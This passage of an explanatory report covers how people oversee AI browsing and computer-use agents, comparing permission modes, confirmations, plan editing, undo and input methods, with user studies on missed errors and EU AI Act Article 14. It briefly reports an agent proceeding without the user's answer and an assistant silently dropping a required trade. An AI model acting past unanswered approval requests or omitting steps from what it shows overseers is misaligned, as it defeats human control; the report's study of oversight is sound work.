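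Only one of the evaluations involved people. Twelve participants each spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They rated its usability at 74.6 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, but only five agreed they would like to use it frequently. Many edited the plan, usually to add personal preferences. Six thought it pointless to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. Four wanted an option besides yes and no.

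### OpenAI's move away from live supervision

A similar worry about irreversible actions shaped Operator, OpenAI's first browsing agent. The *Operator System Card* describes a combination of refusing high-risk tasks, asking for confirmation before critical actions, and monitoring for threats. Sherwood News reported that in an early test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made consequential mistakes 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI reported that its mitigations cut the error rate by about 90%.

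For a later version, OpenAI described three tiers of control:

- The agent should ask before completing an action that changes something in the world, such as a purchase or an email.
- It should refuse high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers.
- On certain sensitive websites, such as email, the user has to supervise in "watch mode".

OpenAI carried this approach into ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in 2025. Its Watch mode stopped the agent when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Most controls are available whether or not anyone is watching, but this one required the user to be present for the agent to continue. A user could still keep the session active without paying attention to it.

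Users could interrupt ChatGPT agent, take over from it or stop it at any point, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. But the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent sometimes went ahead when the user didn't answer its request for feedback. Employers could see less than users could, because the compliance logs available to organisations included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

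OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs people to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser on a remote computer. It has also retired its Atlas browser, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Anyone comparing these products therefore needs to check dates as well as product names.

The traveller could ask ChatGPT Work for her tickets from her phone and then switch the phone off. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks by default before opening a new website. She can instead let it approve addresses that look safe or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. If she has to sign in, she uses a form that keeps her password from the model. Even on a website she has allowed, the agent is designed to ask her in the chat before it confirms a booking or pays.

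OpenAI's current instructions for this browser don't mention watch mode. They describe an agent that works while its user is elsewhere and pauses when it needs her input, so she depends much more on the confirmation message. If that message omits Riverside, she isn't watching a live view that could show it. The instructions say she can ask for a link to take over the browser, but this doesn't always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the reviewer being asked to take over and finding the interface frozen.

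### Permission modes

Permission modes let users decide in advance when an agent must ask for approval. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three for Anthropic's browser agent. In Manual mode, the agent asks before it acts. In Auto mode, it continues while Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe, and sometimes stops to ask. In Skip mode, it doesn't pause for approval and its actions aren't checked automatically, although Anthropic lists a few actions, such as granting authorisations, that need explicit permission in every mode.

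Even Manual mode works differently in the older and newer panels. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that names the websites the agent will visit, and the agent then works within that plan. The newer panel shows no plan, and the user decides before each action whether to allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. Users of the older panel therefore have to foresee problems, while users of the newer one have to spot them one at a time. According to the theories in the previous section, these are quite different tasks.

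Auto is the default mode in the newer panel. Its safety check looks for dangers such as stolen data and malicious instructions on web pages. Choosing Riverside in a departure menu is not dangerous in that sense, so there is no obvious reason for the check to stop it. The traveller would still be protected from a larger loss, because Anthropic prohibits the agent from making purchases in any mode. She would have to pay for the tickets herself, and could look at the booking again then.

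Claude in Chrome also runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding agents generally offer similar modes, from asking before each file edit or command to running without asking. A programmer who lets the agent edit files freely can still inspect the changes afterwards, and can restore earlier versions if she has kept them. Commands that affect more than files, such as one that deletes a live database, need more caution.

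Users can let ChatGPT read from connected apps without asking, or let it take low-risk actions without asking as well. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that when the agent does ask, it shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user may be able to deny the action, allow it once, or allow future low-risk actions through the same account. The last option deserves more thought because one click approves actions the user hasn't seen yet.

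In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents, the developer makes this choice. With user confirmation, the agent asks the user to approve or reject an action before it calls the software that performs it. With return of control, the agent works out the action and its details but passes them to the developer's application instead of acting. The application could show the traveller a form with the station filled in, let her change the station, and then make the booking. A developer who built this form would give users the third option that Magentic-UI's participants wanted.

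The table compares the main controls at the moment a person uses them.

| Control | What the person sees | Options | Can she still undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Intended steps or websites | Accept, edit, ask for changes | The agent has done little or nothing yet |
| Live view | The agent's browser and an account of its actions | Watch, pause, correct | Only if the website allows it |
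| Website permission | The site the agent wants to use | Allow once, always allow, block | Withdrawing permission affects later visits only |
| Action confirmation | The proposed action, in varying detail | Approve or reject, sometimes allow similar actions | Rejection prevents it; after approval it depends on the action |
| Return of control | Whatever the developer's application displays | Whatever it permits, possibly editing | The agent has not acted yet |
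| Takeover | The page as the agent left it | Operate it directly | She can change anything not yet submitted |
| Watch mode (ChatGPT agent, withdrawn) | The agent at work on a sensitive site | Stay, or leave and so pause it | Earlier actions stand |
| Refusal | The agent declines the task | Do it herself or drop it | The agent takes no action |
| Final answer | A summary, any files and the trace | Inspect, ask questions | It depends on the outside service |

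### Undoing an agent's work

Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. This would save them from starting again, but it wouldn't undo what the agent had already done in the world. The traveller could return her agent to the list of fares, pick Central and continue, but she would then own two sets of tickets, because going back wouldn't refund the £38.

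Software can't always tell from an action whether it is reversible. The "Pay" button looks the same for the non-refundable £19 fare and the refundable £34 one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click carries little meaning in itself but can confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to record and audit, but one command can do more damage. Magentic-UI's "maybe irreversible" label is therefore accurate for a click, but it leaves the decision to a language model that needs to have taken in the refund terms.

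A broader rule avoids that judgement. The agent described in Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule would require approval for both fares. It would also require approval for many changes that the user could reverse in seconds, and the complaints about approving a shopping cart suggest that users would object to these requests.

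### What Apple's participants wanted

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues at Apple (2026) tried to map all these choices. They began with nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including Operator and Magentic-UI, watching demonstrations and using each available agent for half an hour. They then showed a draft classification to eight designers, engineers and researchers at a large technology company, who suggested missing themes and better wording in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes.

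The resulting taxonomy has 21 subcategories in four groups:

- User query covers how people phrase requests and what happens when a request is ambiguous.
- Explainability covers what the agent reveals about its actions, reasoning, plans and progress.
- User control covers interruption, high-impact actions, changes to plans, and errors.
- Mental model covers what people understand about the agent's abilities, reach and risks.

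The taxonomy doesn't rank designs. Cheng and colleagues think the field is too young for firm recommendations, which seems fair because its products disappear so quickly.

In the second phase, Cheng and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly simulates the system. Twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests for a holiday rental or an online purchase, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse as if she were an agent. Some tasks went well. In others, the "agent" faced an ambiguous request, got stuck in a loop, made a wrong choice without warning, or approached a risky step such as a payment. Participants talked through their reactions, and the researchers sorted 612 of these remarks into the taxonomy without needing a new subcategory.

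The participants largely agreed that they wanted to approve irreversible actions. They also wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen, although most didn't expect to watch them. Their other preferences varied.

One request was for a trip to Springfield, which is the name of several towns. Some participants wanted an agent to resolve this kind of ambiguity using what it knew about them, such as their location. Others wanted it to ask, at least when the choice mattered. One participant feared being taken to the wrong product without learning that there was another. A traveller could similarly be sent to the wrong Springfield without learning that there were others.

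Participants also disagreed about plans. Some wanted to see one every time, to check that the agent had understood them. Others thought plans were useful only when a task was long, risky or new to the agent. How much detail people wanted in reports depended partly on whether they meant to stay while the agent worked. Someone who planned to leave wanted a short report at the end, while others wanted a brief running account that they could expand. One participant did not want to be told that the agent had clicked the only button on a page, but wanted to know about every decision it made. This is probably the study's most useful suggestion for overseers. A trace built that way would show "chose Riverside over Central" more prominently than twenty clicks.

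One participant expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had got a few orders right, but to hesitate over larger sums. Another imagined users recovering from errors through a tree of the agent's decisions, where they could pick an earlier branch for the agent to follow.

The participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were technically experienced and were reacting to a researcher who imitated an agent. The paper acknowledges that coworkers may give agreeable answers, and that a human stand-in can't reproduce the delays and failures of a real system. The study is good evidence that any one fixed setting would annoy some users, but it can't establish which setting leads people to catch more errors.

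### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these controls compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

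The high-risk category covers listed uses in fields such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants probably falls into this category, but one that buys train tickets doesn't qualify just because it is an agent. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

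Article 14 refers to understanding and bias as well as intervention, so a stop button alone is not enough. But it doesn't prescribe a screen layout or a minimum hit rate. It also requires that people be able to reverse an output, which is hard once an agent has acted on it. For a job applicant, reversal could mean that someone notices a mistaken rejection and reopens the application before the job is filled.

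### Controls that people had and didn't use

The twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study had nearly every control in the table, but they varied widely in how carefully they checked the agent's work. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at results as they appeared. Some investigated only if something looked wrong, so they were likely to miss errors that weren't obvious. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway. Another noticed that it had returned five of six recipes and decided that five would do. The second decision may have been sensible, but an extra control would not have helped in either case.

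Neither Mozannar and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report how many errors participants missed, even though the "agent" in Cheng and colleagues' study deliberately picked wrong dates or the wrong warranty. Later experiments on Magentic-UI's trace do count the errors people caught. Without such counts, a survey would list action confirmation for both a product that asks the traveller to approve "Pay £38?" and one that asks her to approve "Pay £38 for the 05:50 from Riverside, no refund?"

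## Experiments on giving instructions by language, direct manipulation and gesture

A confirmation box that names Riverside gives the traveller a last chance to stop the wrong booking. If she had clicked on Central at the start, the agent would not have had to guess the station. The form of an instruction affects which errors an agent can make, and may affect which errors the person notices afterwards. Researchers have mostly compared forms of instruction by how fast people work and how often they complete the task.

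### Making maps with cartokit

Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, asked 18 people to make interactive maps with three tools:

- cartokit is a map editor with menus, sliders and colour pickers. Each change to a control immediately alters both the map and the JavaScript program that draws it.
- A second version of cartokit adds a prompt box. The language model GPT-5 translates a typed request into the same edits that the controls produce.
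- GitHub Copilot, in its web version, is a chatbot that writes code. It also ran on GPT-5.

Two thirds of the participants were professional data journalists, and the rest were students and researchers. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices, though many of the latter were expert cartographers. Everyone used all three tools, and the researchers balanced the order across the group. With each tool, participants had up to 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* from a picture, the data and light instructions. They then had ten minutes to make any map they liked from two other datasets.

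| Reproducing the newspaper map | cartokit | cartokit with prompts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | Over 30 min |
| Average workload rating (0–20) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

When participants had both controls and a prompt box, they rarely used the box. Typed requests produced 181 of their 2,946 edits, or 6.14%. This figure probably understates how much participants did by prompt, because each small repeated adjustment counted as an edit, but 14 of the 18 also began with the controls and some never typed a prompt. Many said they already knew which control they needed, so describing the change felt like a roundabout way to make it. They typed prompts mainly to avoid tedious work, such as copying one layer's styling to another, the kind of repetition that Hutchins and colleagues thought direct manipulation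 handled badly. Ten participants gave up on the prompt box after it failed, some after a single failure.

Using the controls seemed to change how people later wrote prompts. Ten participants who had started with a version of cartokit wrote Copilot prompts that followed its menus. One asked for a choropleth, a map that shades areas by value, and then specified the data column, the colour, which values should be darker, and how to group them. Ziegler and colleagues think people learned from the controls how to break a map into decisions and what to call them. If so, graphical controls could narrow the gulf of envisioning, because they display choices that people starting from an empty prompt box would have to think of themselves. For example, a traveller who has filled in a rail company's form a few times may remember to mention refunds when writing a prompt.

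The evidence for this is weak because it comes from watching sessions and reading prompts, without a measure of prompt quality. Ziegler and colleagues point out that three of the four near-novices who finished the task with Copilot had used cartokit first. But the balanced ordering meant that two thirds of all participants used Copilot after cartokit, so three out of four is about what chance would produce.

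The large gap between cartokit and Copilot also has causes besides the difference between clicking and typing. cartokit makes only maps, whereas Copilot can write almost any program, including one that doesn't run. All 18 participants had used mapping or graphics software with direct manipulation before, but only 11 had programmed with a language model. Copilot is also dated. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same task descriptions to the coding agent Claude Code, which completed two of the three maps without help. On the third, it styled one layer wrongly and transformed another incorrectly. The first author, who knew the data, spotted both faults and got the agent to fix them in two prompts. A journalist who didn't know the data might have missed the faults and published the map.

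### A map that looks right

Ziegler and colleagues measured completion, time and workload. They did not measure oversight accuracy, but they describe several errors that people caught or missed.

One participant asked cartokit's prompt box to shade a layer by the Democratic lead. GPT-5 shaded it by the total number of votes instead, and the participant didn't notice because the map looked plausible. cartokit prevents more obvious errors, which made this one harder to see. It restricts GPT-5 to a fixed set of valid edits on existing columns, so the model can't break the program, but both columns existed and either would produce a working map. With Copilot, more than half of the participants at some point had code that displayed nothing. This was frustrating, particularly for near-novices who couldn't diagnose the fault, but they could see that something had gone wrong.

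The controls helped people catch other errors. One participant asked for data in steps of 0.25, then saw in the menus that the model had switched the grouping method to "Equal Interval", and guessed that the word "increment" had caused the change. Another asked the model to copy styling between two layers, noticed that they still didn't match, and used the controls to apply three settings the model had missed. Participants found the menus quicker to check than the code, and the map alone often didn't show how much the model had changed. Direct manipulation can therefore help an overseer even when she gives the instruction in words, because the controls display the agent's choices in a form she already knows how to read.

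The experiment came close to counting missed errors. When participants announced that they had reproduced the map, the researchers checked it against a list of requirements that participants hadn't seen and asked for anything missing. Each premature announcement meant that the participant had overlooked a fault or considered it unimportant, but the results don't include a count of these announcements. The perfect completion rates for both versions of cartokit include any maps that participants fixed after such a request.

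### Selecting an object before typing

DirectGPT, which Masson and colleagues built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, combines typing with selection. When a user selects a word and types "synonym", the program sends the model the passage with a blank where the word was, then inserts the replacement it receives, so the model cannot rewrite the rest of the passage. The user can also drag objects or locations into a prompt, so that "draw a black line from here to there" contains two exact points.

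After each prompt, the program removes the object from it and turns the rest into a button. The user can click "synonym" and apply it to other words, or click the line-drawing button and choose two new points. An undo command reverses each operation as a whole, even one that changed five things.

Twelve people with experience of both programming and ChatGPT each made 24 short edits, half with DirectGPT and half with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model. The average task took 56 seconds and 1.9 prompts with DirectGPT, compared with 117 seconds and 3.7 prompts with the replica. Participants reached the three-minute limit in 8% of DirectGPT tasks and 35% of replica tasks. They rated DirectGPT's usability at 92 out of 100 and the replica's at 53.

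The reported 25% improvement in success appears to come from participants' own ratings of how close they got to the target, which averaged 4.84 out of 5 with DirectGPT and 3.89 with the chatbot. A participant who overlooked an unwanted change would still have given a high rating, so the figure doesn't measure oversight accuracy.

Participants said checking was hard because the chatbot returned the whole text after every edit. One called verifying that it had changed only the right part "basically impossible". With DirectGPT, users don't need to check this if they select something first, but they still have to judge whether the replacement is good.

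Selection helped much less with code than with text and images. Participants rated their code edits almost the same with both tools, but their ratings of text and image edits differed greatly. A programmer can type "the first inner for loop" and be understood, but describing the fourth "ran" in a paragraph or one of five identical petals is tiresome. This fits the prediction that typed requests work well when the target is easy to put into words, although participants were judging their own success.

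Feedback about a selection can also mislead. DirectGPT makes the objects in a prompt pulse while the model works, so users can stop it if the wrong ones pulse. But if someone types "turn all circles blue except" and drags in one circle, the circle that pulses is the one that should not change.

### Pointing at "that"

Researchers were combining speech with pointing long before language models. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a system at MIT in which a user moved simple shapes around a large screen by speaking and pointing. Pointing showed which object "that" meant and where "there" was, and the spoken verb gave the action, which pointing can't express. According to Bolt, pointing let people use pronouns, and speech made their gestures more precise.

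To work out what "this one" means, a program has to match the timing of words and hand movements. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) describes a system that records which objects the hand points at, in what order and for how long. When the user speaks, the system keeps the pointing data from 1.5 seconds before the utterance until one second after it. A language model then uses this list and the transcript to identify which object each word refers to. For "put this next to that", the list should contain two objects in the right order, but if the hand lingers over a third object on the way, the list will contain three candidates for the two words.

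Speech recognition and hand tracking can both fail before the model makes any decision. In *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be completely accurate, so they had the system ask the user about ambiguous input. Recognition has improved a lot since then, but a request can be ambiguous even if the system gets every word right. A traveller who points at a row in a list of fares and says "not this one" may be rejecting the train, the price or the station.

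Speakers also prefer shorter descriptions when they can point, according to earlier research cited in *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025). Shorter instructions save effort, but they make tracking errors harder to catch. If the traveller says "the Central train" while the tracker places her finger on the Riverside row, the agent can notice the mismatch and ask which she meant, but it can't do that if she only says "this one". Short prompts are therefore a doubtful measure of success for an interface that has to catch errors.

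### Showing a movement with the hand

El Alaoui and colleagues also tested whether people could specify a movement by demonstrating it. Twelve participants added doors, flocks of birds and flags to a 3D castle. They saw each target as a translucent animation with no description, so they had to find their own words. In one condition they could only speak, in another they could also point, and in the third they could also use both hands to show a size or act out a motion.

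Participants finished 47% of tasks with speech alone, 69% with pointing added and 89% with the full system, which accepted all the inputs. Only the difference between speech alone and the full system was statistically reliable. It was largest for the door tasks, which 3 of 12 people finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with the full system. Time and number of words did not differ reliably. Hand input was more tiring, with average ratings for physical demand rising from 2.9 to 23.3 out of 100, but nine people still chose the full system as the one they would keep.

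"Finished" here means that the participant declared the result satisfactory. El Alaoui and colleagues also compared the results with the targets and found no reliable difference between the conditions on any measure of accuracy. They report the two outcomes separately, so the flag task gives only a minimum for how many people accepted a wrong result. With all the inputs, 11 of 12 people declared their flag finished, but only 9 of the 12 flags had the right kind of wave. With speech alone, 7 people finished and 5 flags were right. At least two people in each condition therefore accepted a wrong flag, either because they didn't see the difference or because they decided it didn't matter. Because these are minimums from a handful of people, they can't show which form of input leads people to accept fewer wrong flags.

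Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. To build a door, the system fits a circle to the path of the hand and calculates the net sweep, which is the difference between the first and final angles, and the total travel, which is the sum of the changes in either direction. A hand that opens an imaginary door by 90 degrees and closes it again has a net sweep of zero and a total travel of 180 degrees. Opening the door by 45 degrees and closing it, twice, gives the same two numbers. The system therefore also gives the language model a simplified version of the path, and the model interprets the motion in light of the user's words.

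Before it finalizes a door, the system shows a ribbon along the path it recorded and a translucent door moving the way it inferred the user intended. This is a good way to expose errors. If the ribbon is right but the door swings the wrong way, the user knows that the tracker worked and the interpretation failed. If she moves on without responding, however, the system treats the preview as approved. That is convenient when she can easily change the door later, but an agent about to buy a non-refundable ticket should treat silence as rejection.

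Adding hand input didn't reduce how often the system asked for clarification, which was in 40% to 42% of turns in every condition. With all the inputs available, 93% of people's next turns after a clarification request included pointing, a size or a motion, but the researchers didn't measure how often these answers resolved the problem.

### Steering agents and robots with ink and clicks

*Inkitiate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users instruct an AI agent with marks and sketches. Users write on a tablet canvas, circle the relevant notes or pictures, and submit them. The agent can then search the web, generate images or rearrange the canvas. While it works, a card shows how it has interpreted the request, which materials it is using and its current step, and includes a button to stop the agent.

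In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an illustrated map of Odysseus's journey. She wants an existing map from the web, but the agent takes the request as an order to draw one. She stops it, adds a mark that tells it to search, and submits the request again. Her handwritten request could be read either way, and the card let her see the agent's mistake before the agent had finished.

Eighteen students tried the system, partly on projects of their own choosing. In those projects, they made 181 handwritten entries, of which 98% contained words, 39% contained marks that pointed to or enclosed something, and only 10% contained sketches of what the user wanted. The students mostly wrote instructions and used marks to show what the words referred to, much as Bolt's users combined speech and pointing. They rated the system as easy to use, but the study had no comparison condition and did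 not count the errors they caught.

Some marks didn't get participants the result they wanted. One participant asked about a single song in a text and received an answer about all eight, and another had to revise local changes to a map repeatedly. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood the marks or had understood them and then acted wrongly. A user deciding how to correct the agent would face the same difficulty. Marks also have no fixed meaning, so an arrow may pick out a detail, connect two ideas or indicate where the answer should go.

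When a user selects something in DirectGPT, the program prevents the model from changing anything outside the selection. Inkitiate lets users formally attach whole objects to a request, but the model must interpret marks inside an object, such as a circle drawn around one song. Although the circle looks like a DirectGPT selection, an overseer who assumes it will confine the agent could be wrong.

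People instructing a robot also need a way to indicate which object they mean. *DeicticVLA* (2026) describes a robot-control model that accepts language or a click on the robot's camera image. Other researchers have used sketches, pointing gestures and gaze. DeicticVLA uses clicks because a click is a single point and varies less from person to person than a drawing. Software that traces the outlines of objects then turns the point into a region of the image. Displaying that outline before the arm moves would let the person check that the robot had selected the right object. Gaze would need such a preview even more, since people often look at things they don't mean to select.

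### One instruction in three forms

Suppose the agent has found the fares, and the list is on the traveller's screen. She wants two seats on the 09:10 from Central, which costs £34 each and is refundable. The next row is the 09:40 from Central, also £34 but with no refund. She could give the instruction in three ways:

- She types "Book the £34 train from Central for both of us."
- She clicks on the 09:10, sets the number of passengers to two, and presses "Buy" herself.
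- She points at the 09:10 and says "Book this one for both of us."

The table lists which errors each form of instruction prevents, allows or makes visible. The entries are inferred from how the forms work, not from experimental results.

| Error | Typing | Direct manipulation | Speech with pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the other £34 train | Allowed; visible if the agent names the time | Prevented, because she picks the row | Prevented if the system tracks her hand correctly |
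| A slip or tracking fault selects the next row | Prevented | Allowed; visible if the row lights up | Allowed, and likelier in mid-air; visible if the row lights up |
| The system mishears a word and books one seat | Prevented, because she types | Prevented | Allowed; visible if it displays what it heard |
| She forgets to consider refunds | Allowed; visible only if she reads the terms | Allowed; visible if the row gives the terms | Allowed; visible if the row gives the terms |
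| The agent understands her but clicks the wrong button | Allowed; visible in a good confirmation or trace | Prevented, because she does the clicking | Allowed; visible in a good confirmation or trace |
| One of forty similar bookings goes wrong | Less likely if her rule is right; a bad rule spoils all forty | Allowed, as she tires | Allowed, as she tires |

When the traveller chooses a train herself by clicking or pointing, the agent cannot choose the wrong one. However, she has to be present when the fares appear, whereas she could have typed a request in the morning and gone to work. A sensible compromise would be for her to type the search, let the agent compare 400 fares, and click on one of the best three, though she would still have to read the refund terms.

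### An experiment to count missed errors

None of these studies compares typing, direct manipulation and gesture on error detection, and none reports a hit rate together with a false-alarm rate. An experiment that did both would need to use the same agent in every condition. Participants could type a request, set it up with clicks and menus, or point and speak. The agent would then fill in the remaining details and display the same kind of summary, which the participant would accept or reject.

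Each person might review 20 bookings with each form of input, including four with errors planted by the researchers. The agent could switch to the neighbouring train, drop the refund, book only one seat or add unwanted insurance. Planting errors helps separate two ways a form of input can help: preventing mistakes and making people better at noticing them. If the researchers relied on the agent's natural mistakes, people who clicked would have fewer and different errors to catch. The researchers could count natural mistakes in a separate set of bookings.

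A second group would judge the same summaries after reading a statement of what the traveller wanted. If they caught as many errors as the people who had clicked or pointed, then choosing by hand would not have helped people find errors. If they caught fewer, that would support the idea that people develop standards for judging a result by working on the task themselves.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. With 48 people in the first group, there would be 192 wrong bookings for each form of input. If hit rates were 50% for one form and 70% for another, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, treating every decision as independent. With 12 people who each saw one wrong booking per form, the margin would be about 38 points, so the 20-point difference could easily be chance. Because a fifth of the bookings would be wrong, hit rates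 would probably be higher than in everyday use.

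## Experiments on plans, confirmations and live supervision

Researchers have tested whether people can stop an agent's errors by editing its plan, approving its actions or watching it work. The results are only modestly encouraging, and they are better for preventing errors than for catching them in progress.

### Four strategies on live websites

Earlier studies mostly tested one interface feature at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether a confirmation box helps more than an editable plan. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four whole strategies instead. It describes each strategy by its delegation structure, meaning how the person and the agent divide up the work and the decisions, and its engagement level, meaning how closely the person is involved.

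A user's involvement in planning can vary separately from her involvement in execution. After agreeing on a plan, the traveller could go out while the agent works or stay to approve each step. She could also skip the plan and either wait to hear from the agent or watch every click. These examples are invented.

Forty-eight people took part, working on live websites. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of strategy more reliably affected how often the agent took a problematic action than how often people corrected one once it was visible. Problematic actions were less common under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones they could see. Participants did not favour any single strategy in their ratings, and the clearest differences between contexts were in how much they trusted the agent.

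Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest why intervention lagged behind. Even with a control available, people had to recognise during the run that a particular moment called for their judgement. If the traveller sees the agent pick Riverside from a menu, it looks like any other menu choice, with no sign that the agent has just settled something she cares about.

The lower rate of problematic actions has at least two possible explanations. People may have corrected bad plans before the agent carried them out. Alternatively, having a written plan may have narrowed what the agent did, which would have improved its behavior even if everyone had approved the plan without reading it. A comparison group whose software approved every plan automatically would separate the two explanations.

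### Why intervention rates can mislead

Researchers can measure how well overseers intervene only when problematic actions occur and become visible. If an oversight strategy prevents some of these actions, its overseers are tested on a different set of actions than overseers using another strategy.

Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings with a plan and 100 without. Some of its errors are obvious, such as searching for the wrong day, and a plan would reveal most of them. Others are subtle, such as taking a non-refundable fare, and arise only after the search. The overseer is equally alert in both sets and corrects 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

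| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors that occur | 25 | 5 |
| Subtle errors that occur | 15 | 15 |
| Errors she corrects | 20 + 3 = 23 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Success at intervening | 23 of 40 (58%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 17 | 13 |

Her success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points although she is just as good at spotting errors, and she ends up with fewer bad bookings. If the plan had removed subtle errors instead, her success rate would have risen, again with no change in her ability. The estimate also gets noisier as errors get rarer. In this example, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points without a plan and 21 with one. The lack of an equal gain in intervention is therefore weak evidence about how planning affects people's vigilance.

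A more useful figure is the share of runs that end with an uncorrected error. If each run contains at most one error, this share equals *O* × (1 − *S*), where *O* is how often errors occur and *S* is how often people correct them. The share is 17% without a plan and 13% with one. To measure vigilance by itself, researchers would have to plant errors, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section, but only after people had approved the plan.

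### What people notice in a plan

Showing everyone the same plans avoids part of this problem. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with 248 people recruited online, who used an assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a long outdated model, and used simulated tools instead of real banks and airlines. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action.

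About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. Separately, about half could approve or change each action, while the rest let the assistant act on its own. These two splits made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

He and colleagues expected that editing the plan, like debugging a program, would put people in a critical frame of mind. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% in every group, so the chance to edit made no difference.

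Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all six would also have scored 50%. Most participants came close to that. The table covers the 63 people who had no control over either stage. Its distrust figures are calculated from the published rates of calibrated trust.

| Task | Original plan | People who distrusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11% | 0% |
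| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 21% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% |
| Setting and changing alarms | Correct | 6% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | Correct | 13% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

This group had a hit rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, so it was hardly more likely to distrust a flawed plan than a correct one.

Some of this is due to the grading, because participants had to predict the outcome while the researchers graded what the plan contained. The flawed credit-card plan usually led to the right result, so trusting it was reasonable. The Japan plan was correct, but the assistant nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Participants' trust is harder to excuse in the currency task, where 89% of the group trusted a plan that put two trades into one step. Because of this, the assistant made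 only one of the trades every time.

People who could edit that plan had a button for splitting a step, and a tutorial had explained the format. Even so, only 10% to 13% of them ended up with the right trades, though this was a statistically reliable improvement on zero.

Editing also made good plans worse. Average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to 3.6 or 3.7, and it fell for all three plans that had started out correct. In the alarm task, correct outcomes dropped from 95% to 75% among people who let the assistant run. He and colleagues excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans each, so the true average decline may be slightly larger.

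Participants may have added so little because they were working from somebody else's written request. A traveller editing her own plan might know something the agent doesn't, such as that her friend is ill, but the participants had no such private knowledge to add.

### Approving each action

In the two groups that controlled execution, the assistant displayed each proposed action on a card. Participants could let it proceed, type feedback, or choose an action from a list and fill in the details. Of the 124 people in these groups, 114 changed at least one action. They specified an action by hand 445 times, but typed feedback 91 times before an action and 163 times afterwards. The mapmakers in the previous section also preferred menus to a prompt box.

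People's involvement reliably improved the outcome of one task, the trip to Japan. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. The assistant had made a specific wrong choice that people could check against the request before approving it, but most still ended up with the wrong trip.

Action approval failed on the currency task because the assistant proposed a single action for the combined step, so it never asked anyone to approve the missing trade. None of the 64 people who controlled only the execution got the right outcome, but many realised that something was wrong. After the run, 44% of them distrusted the outcome, although only 20% had distrusted the plan. In the group with no controls, distrust rose from 11% to 48%.

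People therefore judged this result much better than they had judged the plan, and approving the actions gave them no advantage. An overseer has nothing to reject when an agent leaves something out. If the traveller's agent buys one ticket instead of two, a confirmation box can reveal the mistake only if it shows the order next to her original request.

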